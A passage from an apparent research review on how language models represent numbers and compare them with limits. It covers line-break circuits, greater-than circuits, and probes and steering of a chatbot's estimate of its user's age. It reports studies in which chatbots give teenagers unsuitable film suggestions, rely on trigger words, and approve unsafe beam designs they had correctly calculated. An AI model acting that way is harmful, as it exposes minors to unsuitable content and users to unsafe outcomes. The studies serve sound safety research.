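They made this change in three early layers at the last two tokens, and adjusted the count at the earlier token to match. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens for earlier line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might, for example, use the longest length or an average of recent ones.

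### How attention heads detect the limit

Haiku compares the count with the width using attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from each earlier token's activation. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head copies from that key's token.

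In a simplified version of the mechanism, the count *i* is a point on a circle at angle ω*i*, and the width *k* is a point at angle ω*k*. If the head rotates the count by a further angle ωε, the dot product is

cos(ω(*k* − *i* − ε)).

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters are left, whatever the width. If the model instead represented both quantities along a single straight direction, the dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which has no natural threshold. For ages, this product is 342 for a 19-year-old with a limit of 18, 378 for an 18-year-old with a limit of 21, and 450 for a 25-year-old with a limit of 18. The value for the person who is too young falls between the values for the two who are old enough, so no single cutoff separates them.

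Haiku has heads that perform such a rotation, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. The archival version of their paper (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In the residual stream, the similarity between the directions for count and width peaks at only about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. Inside a boundary head, it is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

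One boundary head isn't enough to track how many characters are left, because its output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve for the number of characters left. Two dimensions capture 92 percent of the variation along this curve. As before, removing these dimensions mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and changing the position on the curve changed the probability of a break.

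### Adding the next word

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond when a line is approaching its length limit, regardless of the next word. Some later features respond only if the predicted word is too long for the remaining space, and they raise the probability of a line break. Others lower that probability when the word just fits.

About 90 percent of the way through the model, the space left on the line, *r*, and the length of the next word, *n*, are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, *u* and *v*. Their sum is roughly *r*·*u* + *n*·*v*, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word is too long to fit (*n* > *r*) from the rest. Both quantities remain smooth until this step, as in the example of a smooth age curve with a steep readout.

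Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. In 91 percent of comparisons, a randomly chosen place that needed a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen place that didn't. Some of the errors arise because Haiku predicts a different next word. The researchers also say that the boundary is only part of the explanation, since many words consist of several tokens.

Irrelevant text can disrupt the comparison. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes, made Haiku much less likely to break the line, because attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@". Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly related to code. A stray "18+" in a message might interfere with a comparison of ages in the same way, but that is a guess.

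### The search for the same structure in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at T-Tech looked for this structure in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained probes at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (*R²*) | Layer of best probe | Variation in three dimensions |
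|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma 3) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The stronger models also represented character count along a smooth curve, and the sparse autoencoders had features that each peaked at a different position in the line. But the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and three dimensions captured most of the variation, whereas Anthropic's researchers needed six.

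The single line width weakens the comparison with Haiku. When every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters written so far determines the number remaining, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The restricted range of examples may also explain why the curve needed fewer dimensions.

A probe's score can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Of the two Pythia models, the smaller had a count that was slightly easier to read, but the larger predicted almost twice as many line breaks. T-Tech did not intervene on activations or look for boundary heads. For line breaks, the comparison with the limit, which is the step that matters most for legal ages, has therefore been worked out only in Haiku.

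### An earlier circuit for "greater than"

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had already studied a comparison in GPT-2, a much older model. The researchers gave the model short unfinished sentences about, for example, a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and examined its predictions for the next two digits. On average, it gave years after the start year 81.7 percentage points more probability than the start year and earlier ones.

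To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers replaced each part's input with its value from a sentence whose start year ended in "01". A few attention heads copy the start year's last two digits, "32", to the end of the sentence. Neurons in the last four of the 12 layers then raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the original year and the rest of the model received "01", the model kept 89.5 percent of its performance. When the researchers swapped these inputs, the model favoured the wrong years by 36.6 points.

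Each neuron raises the model's scores for some end years and lowers them for others. The combined effect of the ten most important neurons in one layer is roughly "greater than", although no single neuron compares the years.

The years are arranged in order in the activations, like ages on an age curve, but Hanna and colleagues could not show that the order matters. Removing the ordered dimensions had little effect on performance. Even after they removed all the year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' output, the difference in probability was still 64.7 points.

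The circuit also works for "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17". But for "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the start should be earlier, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and still predicts later years. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it predicts 32. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorized answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

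A similar circuit would be unreliable for legal ages because some rules apply from 18 and others only under 18. A rule that applies from 18 also requires "greater than or equal to" rather than "greater than", since it includes 18-year-olds.

### Comparing numbers without the curve

A model can represent numbers on a curve without using the curve to compare them. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5 7B which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The numbers form a curve in the model's activations, but changing a number's position along one straight direction was enough to change the answer.

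An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. The activation there then contains

*v*₁·*f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂·*f*₂(*y*₂),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and each *f* rises with its number. Twelve neurons do most of the comparison. Six in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the numbers, and six in layer 15 combine the results. The outcome is a single direction that represents which number is larger.

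This resembles the last step in Haiku, where the space left and the length of the next word also lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The model adds the two numbers' representations, which avoids the problem with multiplying ages and limits. A model could apply an age rule this way without boundary heads. But the two numbers always differed by at least 10, so the experiment doesn't show how precisely the mechanism would separate 17 from 18. Hindupur and colleagues also note that the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

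Probes also have trouble with close numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested probes on pairs of numbers written in different notations. Probes that estimated the size of each number were too noisy to compare two numbers that differed by less than a factor of two. Probes trained directly on which number was larger generally did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. A model may therefore compare 17 with 18 more precisely than a probe's estimates of the two numbers would suggest.

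Models may also use shortcuts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the two lengths were close. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2 percent of the variation in the preferences of the Qwen3 4B base model. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76 percent.

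An age in months could cause the same kind of error. Someone aged 215 months is one month short of 18 years old, but 215 is a much larger number than 18. The model's answer might depend on whether the size of the number or the unit has more influence.

### From line widths to legal limits

When a 17-year-old asks about buying vodka in Graz, a model that works like Haiku would place 17 on an age curve and recall a limit of 18. It would then compare the two numbers, represent the result as a status such as "too young", and use that status in its reply.

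Only the first step has direct evidence from ages. Wurgaft and colleagues found an age curve in Llama 3.1 8B and showed that moving along it changes the age the model gives in arithmetic problems. Bhalla and colleagues steered the same model along curves for several quantities and report that its outputs changed smoothly. For ages, they tracked the words "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly", none of which is a legal status.

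The closest evidence for a limit that the model must recall comes from birth years. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" without giving either year. Five dimensions of the activations at a person's name predicted the birth year with an *R²* above 0.8 in three models. Shifting the activation along the main direction flipped yes-or-no answers more often than shifting it in a random direction.

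A recalled number can therefore influence a comparison, but Llama 3 8B was only about 76 percent accurate with the best of ten prompts. El-Shangiti and colleagues also counted how often answers flipped, but didn't check whether they flipped when the shifted year passed the other person's. An equivalent experiment on age limits would need that check.

The evidence is stronger for a separate signal that a condition holds. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They then copied activations from other prompts into the last token. In some of these prompts the number no longer met the condition, and in others it still did but the rule swapped "dog" and "cat".

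In layers 20 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B, copying the activation from a prompt where the number failed the condition changed nearly every answer, while copying it from a prompt with the words reversed changed almost none. These layers therefore represent whether the condition holds. The activation represents the next word only from layer 23 on. A similar sequence appeared in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, and in all six languages tested.

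A signal for "old enough" could work like this, but the prompts stated the limit, so the models did not have to recall it. The link from the signal to the answer was also less general than the signal. For example, a direction that swapped the answers "dog" and "cat" did not swap "fox" and "owl". Similarly, a model might have one signal for "too young" but convert it into an answer differently in different conversations.

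| Step | Line breaks in Haiku | Age rules | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent the quantity | Character count on a curve | Shown for ages in arithmetic | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Find the limit | Line width, at earlier line breaks | Conjecture | Recalled birth years (El-Shangiti and colleagues) |
| Compare them | Boundary heads | Conjecture | Two-digit numbers (Hindupur and colleagues) |
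| Represent the result | Features for a word that won't fit | Conjecture | Conditions in stated rules (Thavarasa and Sukumar) |
| Produce the answer | A line break or the next word | Conjecture | Answers to the same stated rules (Thavarasa and Sukumar) |

A model may compare a quantity with a limit correctly and still give a reply that doesn't reflect the comparison. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* that Claude Opus 5 could calculate precisely how much load a beam could bear but rejected only 1 of 20 designs that exceeded the limit. Stating the limit in the prompt doesn't guarantee a sharp change in the model's replies either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open models' decisions about whether to answer barely changed when the prompt gave a different numerical threshold.

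### Why an age rule might work differently

A model can infer a line's maximum width from the text, but it usually has to recall a legal limit from training. It could compare ages perfectly and still give the wrong answer about Graz because it recalled the American drinking age. Ages are easier in one respect, since the user often states the number, so the model doesn't have to count characters.

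Line breaking and age rules also need different information from the comparison. Boundary heads respond when a line is nearly full, and the model needs to know how much space is left because words vary in length. An age rule depends only on which side of the limit someone is on, so a limit of 18 has to treat an 18-year-old and a 60-year-old alike. The flat boundary in Haiku's last step is therefore a better analogy for age rules than the boundary heads are.

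Training may matter most. Line breaks are far more common in training text than any single age rule, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the line-breaking mechanism may be so clear because Haiku performs the task so well. Lines also come in many widths, so a general method of comparison is useful for predicting line breaks. Many age rules use one of a few legal limits, such as 18 and 21, and a model could memorize which ages count as "old enough" for each.

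Researchers could test whether a model compares an age with the limit by changing the limit and replacing the average activation for one age with that for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. If the answer changes at the right age for limits of 18 and 21 but not for an invented limit, the model is more likely to be recalling memorized answers than comparing the two numbers.

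Researchers should also look for the limit at several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, partly because they did not expect Haiku to represent the line width only at line breaks. A recalled age limit might similarly be present only at "vodka", "Graz" or the question mark.

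## Reading and changing a model's estimate of its user's age

The previous sections covered the ages of people mentioned in a text, such as Alice and Bob. When someone asks a chatbot about buying vodka, the legal limit usually applies to the user, who may never state an age. Researchers use the term "user model" for the information about the user, including age, that a chatbot's activations encode. They have trained probes that sort users into broad age groups with high accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions changes the chatbot's advice. But much of that accuracy may come from the topics and style of the training conversations, and the age groups are too broad to show how a model represents the difference between 17 and 18.

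### Four age groups in Llama 2

In 2022, Anne Lauscher and colleagues trained probes to read the sociodemographic traits of people who wrote reviews and social media posts. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did something similar for users of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

They found no suitable set of real chats labelled with the users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write conversations between an assistant and a made-up user. The 4,000 conversations for age cover children (under 13), adolescents (13 to 17), adults (18 to 64) and older adults (over 64). The line between adolescents and adults is at 18, the usual age of majority.

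The instructions called for a topic or way of talking that reflected the user's age, and left open whether the user would mention that age. As a check, GPT-4 classified each conversation by age group, and its answer matched the label 88 percent of the time. The mismatch was between children and adolescents in 6.9 percent of conversations and between adults and older adults in 3.9 percent. All other mismatches, including any between adolescents and adults, accounted for only about 1 percent. The fictional users on either side of 18 were easy to tell apart, presumably because most of the adults were well over 18.

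Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on every layer. For the reading probes, they added the sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and recorded the activation at its last token. Each probe separates one age group from the other three, and accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. For the control probes, they left out the extra sentence and used the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot's answer.

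The steering method added a probe's direction to the model's activations in layers 20 to 29 throughout the reply. The test used 30 questions, such as how to stay socially active. The model answered each question twice, once steered towards "adolescent" and once towards "older adult", and GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its group.

| Method | Correct age group | Steered answers matched correctly |
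|---|---|---|
| Reading probe | 98% | 90% |
| Control probe | 96% | 100% |
| Asking the chatbot in a user message | 48% | – |
| Asking it in a system message | 49% | – |
| Starting its reply with "I think the age of this user is" | 60% | – |

The control probe was slightly worse at reading the user's age but better at changing the model's answers. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probe learned from activations for the many tasks users request, while the reading probe learned only from the task of guessing an age.

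The steered answers differed in tone as well as content. When asked for outdoor activities, the chatbot opened with "Hey there!" for an adolescent and suggested rock climbing. For an older adult, it suggested bird watching and croquet. The model's replies therefore depend on this direction, but the test was easy because the two groups are at least 48 years apart and GPT-4 would have matched half the pairs by guessing. None of the questions were about whether the user was old enough to do something.

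The researchers also built a dashboard called TalkTuner, which shows users the chatbot's estimate of them and lets them change it. In a trial with 19 people, the estimates of age, gender and education averaged 78 percent accuracy after six turns. All the participants were 18 or over, so the trial didn't test whether the probe recognises real minors. Three participants noticed that the estimates changed often and that the chatbot forgot what they had told it at the start.

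### How much the words give away

Chen and colleagues argue that the probes do more than pick up information from the text, because their accuracy increases in deeper layers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a classifier that uses no language model and only counts short strings of words and letters. It identified the age group in 98 percent of the same kind of conversations, as often as the reading probe and slightly more often than the control probe. It did equally well when given only the users' messages.

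When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama 2, accuracy fell to 88 percent, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out a user model. The steering results are separate evidence, because word counts can't explain why changing the activations changes the advice. But steering would have the same effect if the direction represented "writes like a teenager" rather than the user's age.

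A probe trained on artificial conversations may also fail on real ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) put statements about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes to read the stated traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The comparison is imperfect because the labels for natural conversations came from the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Age was not among the 13 traits, but if the same pattern holds for age, a probe trained on "I'm 17" could miss a 17-year-old who never says so.

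Holmov and colleagues also found that steering one trait affects others. Their best method changed 78 percent of Llama's answers about the steered trait and, on average, 37 percent of its answers about the other 12. Steering towards "adolescent" might similarly change a chatbot's estimate of the user's education or income, and either change could alter its reply.

### Stated ages and stereotypes

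The conversations from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 mix a user's age with stereotypes about that age. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two. Its users either introduced themselves with an age, as in "Hello, I am a 16-year-old", or gave no information. They then made six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, on topics that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The study trained its probes only on the introductions.

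The "teenager" group ran from 11 to 19, so the line between teenagers and adults was at 20 instead of 18. The introductions gave ages of 8 to 10 for children, 15 and 16 for teenagers, 30 to 50 for adults and 70 to 90 for older adults. A probe could therefore put the boundary between teenagers and adults anywhere from 17 to 29 and still classify every stated age correctly.

The table shows how often each method gave the stated age group after six rounds on neutral topics. The indirect questions were ones like "How much sleep should I get at my age?"

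| Model | Probe | "What is my age?" | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 91% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67% | 25% | 43% |

Most of the failures were answers that mentioned no age group. When asked indirect questions, Gemma mentioned no group in 56 percent of its answers and named a single wrong one in only 0.4 percent.

When users gave no age and talked about neutral topics, the correct label for the probes to predict was "no information". By the end of the conversation, they instead predicted "child" every time for Gemma and about 90 percent of the time for Llama. Neither model called the user a child when asked directly. The probes were trained only on opening messages, so this result may be a probe error rather than an assumption the models make.

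Stereotypes did affect the estimate. After conversations about stereotypically teenage topics, such as going to the mall, the probe classified 42 percent of Gemma's users and 20 percent of Llama's as teenagers, compared with none after neutral conversations. Stereotypes also changed the probe's accuracy when users had stated their age. For Gemma users who had said they were teenagers, stereotypes about children lowered accuracy from 76 to 61 percent, but stereotypes about older adults raised it to 97 percent. A probe that followed the topic would have become less accurate in both cases. Perhaps Gemma's probe drifts towards "child" in any long conversation, and talk of older people's interests cancels the drift.

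Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer the models back towards a stated group. With this steering, the models rated the user's own group as the most likely in more than 77 percent of cases after conversations with conflicting stereotypes. Steering towards "no information" was less successful, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before when answering indirect questions.

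### When someone else takes over the keyboard

A chatbot also has to update its estimate if a parent takes over from a child. A small project from 2025 tested how quickly this happens in Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 28 layers. The researcher took 600 of the GPT-3.5 conversations that Chen and colleagues had published, added the same sentence about the user's age, and trained a probe for each of the four age groups at every layer. Accuracy rose towards the middle layers and then stayed high, reaching 95 percent for some probes. In a two-dimensional map of layer 20, the groups blended gradually into one another in order of age.

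The researcher then had Gemini 2.5 write 48 conversations, four for each of the 12 possible changes from one age group to another. Each had five user messages, the first two from one age group and the last three from another. In one version, the users announced the change, for example when a child had to go to bed and the mother took over. In the other, the change came without warning, for example when a request for help with an office memo followed a conversation about a teddy bear.

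After each turn, the probe at layer 20 estimated the user's age group. It detected the new group almost immediately when the user announced the change. Unannounced changes took up to two turns on average to detect, depending on the new group. The probe detected changes to adolescent at once, whether or not the user announced them. In one unannounced change from child to adult, the probe's estimate was still "adolescent" near the end of the conversation.

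These results show how quickly the evidence in the activations shifts, but that evidence may be mostly vocabulary. The message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activated the probe for children, and a request for fun things to do in retirement activated the probe for older adults. Removing words from such messages showed that the nouns were responsible. Garg's word counter also reached 98 percent on the conversations by GPT-3.5, so the counter might follow a change from teddy bears to memos just as fast.

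### Encoding an age without stating it

The same project tested whether Llama 3.2 3B could report the age group that its activations encode. After each of the 600 conversations, the researcher asked which group the user belonged to. The model overwhelmingly answered "child", so it was usually right about children and wrong about everyone else. Moving the question to the start didn't help. In a second test, the researcher assigned a random six-character code to each group and asked the model to include the code for the user's group in its reply. Accuracy was again low, though highest for children.

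The preference for "child" may partly come from the question, which listed "child" first. The researcher counted the first group named in each answer, so a reply that repeated the list would have counted as "child". Changing the order of the options would test this.

Other models have a smaller gap between what a probe can read and what the model reports. Llama 2 chose the right age group 60 percent of the time with the most helpful prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right age group in 91 percent of its direct answers, but its task was easier because the users had said how old they were.

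The researcher narrowed the gap by steering the activations at layer 20 towards the user's true group, which made the model more accurate at naming the group and choosing the code. Steering away from the true group made the model less accurate overall at choosing the code. The researcher interprets this as greater access to knowledge the model already had. But steering towards the true group also gives the model the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the model retrieved its own estimate. Steering towards a wrong group would be a useful control. If the model named that group just as readily, the steering would be supplying the answer.

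Of these experiments, the code test is the closest to applying an age limit, because the model has to use the user's age to choose a different output. A model that fails it could still treat minors differently in practice, since it could refuse a request without naming an age group.

### Age as a direction in an economic game

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) tested whether age affects a decision. Llama 3.1 8B played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Each prompt gave the model a gender and an age from 20 to 60. This age belongs to the character the model plays, so the experiment doesn't test the model's estimate of its user's age.

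Ma defined the direction for age at each layer as

*v*(age) = *R*(40) − *R*(20),

where *R* is the average activation over all games with a character of that age. The other details of the prompt varied at random, so their effects should roughly cancel. To remove any remaining overlap with another variable, such as gender, Ma subtracted the part of *v*(age) that points along that variable's direction *w*:

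*v*(age) − (*v*(age)·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

The last step measured how far the result points along the direction that separates giving 10 dollars from giving nothing. Age aligned closely with that direction in the first two layers but only weakly in later ones.

Age had no detectable effect on whether the model gave money in the 571 games, out of 1,000, in which it got the arithmetic right. Each extra year added an estimated 0.001 to the log-odds of giving (95 percent confidence interval −0.015 to 0.017). Over 40 years, that interval ranges from roughly halving the odds to roughly doubling them, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. By comparison, telling the model that it would meet the other player afterwards multiplied the odds by 2.26.

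Ma reports steering for gender but not for age, and its effects were hard to control. Of 1,891 combinations of layer and strength, 320 gave a significant effect of gender on giving. In 315 of those, female characters were more likely to give, even when the steering was away from "female". Steering along a direction that separates two groups in the activations therefore doesn't always change behaviour as intended.

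The experiment's ages start at 20, so it can't show what happens at 18, but researchers could use its method to find out by computing the direction from each age to the next. In the earlier example of a step, the directions from 16 to 17 and from 17 to 18 would have a cosine similarity of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, while those from 16 to 17 and from 18 to 19 would be the same.

### Why age groups cannot locate a boundary at 18

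The labels "adolescent" and "adult" imply a boundary at 18, but a probe learns its boundary from the training conversations. In Chen and colleagues' data, the adult group covers 47 ages in about 1,000 conversations. Even if the ages were evenly spread, only about 21 of those conversations would have an 18-year-old user. If the typical adult in the training conversations asks about mortgages, the probe may classify a 19-year-old student as an adolescent.

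The probes are linear, which also suggests that they use more than a count of years. A linear probe's output only rises or only falls along a straight line, so if activations differed by age along a single line, a probe for adolescents couldn't give a high value at 15 and low values at both 8 and 40. Adolescents' activations must therefore differ from the others in some further direction. This difference could come from activations following a curve as age increases, or from topics such as homework.

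Some newer studies use exact ages or birth years, but not to train probes for the ages of chatbot users. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trains probes in Llama 2 7B on the birth years of named people and measures how steering changes the decade the model gives. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) steers models that estimate ages in whole years from photographs. Yang and colleagues tested audio models on speech in which users stated exact ages, but none of those ages was near 18.

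To study a legal limit at 18, researchers could write conversations that differ only in the user's stated age, covering every age from 13 to 25. They could train a regression to predict age from the model's activations, leaving out 17 and 18, and then apply it to those two ages. If the model represents age smoothly, the predictions should be about a year apart. A much wider gap than for other held-out pairs, such as 15 and 16 or 20 and 21, would suggest a boundary, although the regression could miss a boundary that lies in a direction it doesn't use.

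The same users could then talk about topics that don't fit their age. For example, a 17-year-old could ask about taxes, or a 40-year-old could talk about loving dinosaurs. If the estimate follows the topic more than the stated age, the probe is detecting style and can't show how the model represents a limit that depends on a birthday.

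## Answers and refusals when the user's age changes

Models sometimes answer that a person is over 18 but not over 13. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports this contradiction in 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, or 3.2 percent. A model that compared a single estimate of the person's age with each limit would never contradict itself this way.

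The researchers gave recordings of 278 American children, all under 13, to models that take spoken input. In separate prompts, they asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times per clip and repeated part of the experiment with transcripts.

The model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni had the largest mismatch between its yes-or-no answers and its age estimates. On short clips of spontaneous speech, it said the speaker was over 13 in 39.5 percent of its answers but estimated an age over 13 only 8.9 percent of the time. With transcripts of six-second clips from another group of children, the mismatch was reversed. Its average estimate was 22.4 years, but it said the speaker was over 13 only 1.2 percent of the time.

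Some disagreement between Nemotron's answers is normal because it picks its words partly at random. Stewart and colleagues argue that randomness can't explain a 30-point gap on the same clips, or why the gap reverses for transcripts. A smooth age curve with one steep readout can't easily explain the gap either, since both answers would depend on the same position on the curve. Nemotron may estimate a different age depending on the question, or answer the yes-or-no question without estimating an age.

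The error rate in the experiment also depends heavily on how refusals are counted. On six-second clips, GPT-4o Audio Preview wrongly classified children as over 13 in 42.5 percent of its answers, excluding refusals. The error rate would be 14.7 percent if a service treated every refusal as a sign of a child, and 80.1 percent if it treated every refusal as a sign of an adult.

Because every speaker was under 13, these results don't show how the models would treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old. That comparison would also need different wording, because a model could reasonably answer that someone who turned 18 yesterday is not "over 18", even though they have reached the legal limit.

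### A teenager asks for a film

A chatbot can have the user's age in its prompt and still give an unsuitable reply. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, added the line "User feature: user is a teen." to 118 requests and gave them to six models. Of these requests, 43 were about things like e-cigarettes, cocktails or finding sexual partners, and the other 75 were for films or series to watch, with no hint of anything harmful.

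The requests came from *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models use what earlier conversations reveal about a user. Models did almost perfectly on its requests for explicit content but poorly on its requests for entertainment.

Misra and colleagues had another model judge whether each reply was suitable for someone aged 13 to 17. The judge counted any film or series for adults as unsuitable, including those rated R or TV-MA, and counted refusals as suitable. As a check, they had three models judge one set of replies, and the three agreed 85.3 percent of the time.

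The table shows the percentage of unsuitable replies. For the last three columns, the researchers changed one word in each film or series request, for example from "a good movie" to "an explicit movie".

| Model | Substances or sex | Films and series | With "explicit" | With "naughty" | With "vulgar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
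| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 33.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 11.6 | 85.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 60.5 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 |

All six models did worse on the harmless-looking requests, although Gemini's difference could be due to chance. Comparing topics can't show why, because a request for a film differs from one for an e-cigarette in many ways. Changing one word is a better test, because the user is still a teenager and a suitable reply still has to avoid films for adults.

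Five of the six models gave fewer unsuitable replies when the request contained "explicit" or "naughty", though Claude's improvement could be due to chance. In the two models whose refusals the researchers examined, the improvement came largely from refusing or redirecting the request. Gemini was the exception, giving unsuitable replies to more than 90 percent of these requests.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the models may rely partly on words associated with harm and less on who is asking. That would explain why ordinary requests got worse replies, since they contain nothing that triggers a refusal.

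But ordinary requests may also have been harder for the models. To answer one well, a model has to recall which films are for adults, whereas it can refuse a request for "explicit" films without recalling any ratings. One reply from Qwen3.5 4B took the user's age into account but still included *Moonlight*, an R-rated film, in a list "tailored specifically for a teen audience".

The researchers also examined activations in Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 4B. They used 51 pairs of requests in which the original word and its replacement had the same number of tokens. They copied the activations at that word from one version into the other, one layer at a time. In the early layers, this moved the rate of unsuitable replies towards the rate for the version the activations came from, but the effect disappeared before the middle layers.

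Misra and colleagues see this as evidence that the models' behaviour is highly sensitive to single words. But it adds little to the behavioural test, because replacing the activation at a word in the first layers is almost the same as replacing the word itself. The effect probably fades in deeper layers because later tokens have already copied the information.

The experiment did not include swapping the activation at "teen", so it doesn't show how the models represent age. That swap would be worth trying. The line about the user came after the request, so the activation at "teen" could already reflect whether the request suits a teenager.

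*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* describes every user as a minor, so its results can't show how much the stated age changed the replies. Some models might refuse to recommend "explicit" films to a 40-year-old too. With Qwen3.5 4B, the researchers also described the user as a child, as thirteen, fourteen, fifteen or sixteen, and as a high school sophomore, who is usually 15 or 16. Requests without a warning word got worse replies with every description.

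The standard for a suitable reply also differs from a legal age limit. Under the American film-rating system, viewers under 17 need a parent or guardian with them to see an R-rated film. A 17-year-old can see one alone, but the judge counted R-rated films as unsuitable for 17-year-olds too.

### Stating the age and adding instructions

Developers can give a chatbot safety instructions along with the user's age. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in 32,555 simulated conversations, mostly about mental health, between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, and another model judged the chatbots' replies on 22 safety criteria.

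About half of the conversations had no system prompt. The rest had one that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions to put safety first, avoid romantic role-play and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent without this prompt and 24.9 percent with it. Every chatbot failed less often with the prompt, but none avoided failures altogether.

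The prompt helped most with behaviour it specifically discouraged. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. This suggests the instructions mattered more than the age. Mock and colleagues always included both in the prompt, so their results can't separate the two effects. A third set of conversations, with a prompt that gave only the age, would separate them.

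The researchers also read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. When a chatbot missed the risk to a teenager in its reasoning, 66 percent of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't plan all the necessary steps, 58 percent still failed, compared with 14 percent when it planned all of them.

### Chatbots that estimate an age and carry on

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found a similar gap between recognizing a user's age and acting on it. The researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. At the time, all five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

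The simulated children were 5, 7, 9 or 11 years old. Some stated their age, birthday or school year, with spelling to match their age, as in "i am in kindrgartin". Others only gave hints, such as a question about a maths problem or a favourite television programme. Simulated teenagers and adults gave only hints, such as asking about a varsity soccer team or a salary negotiation. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was.

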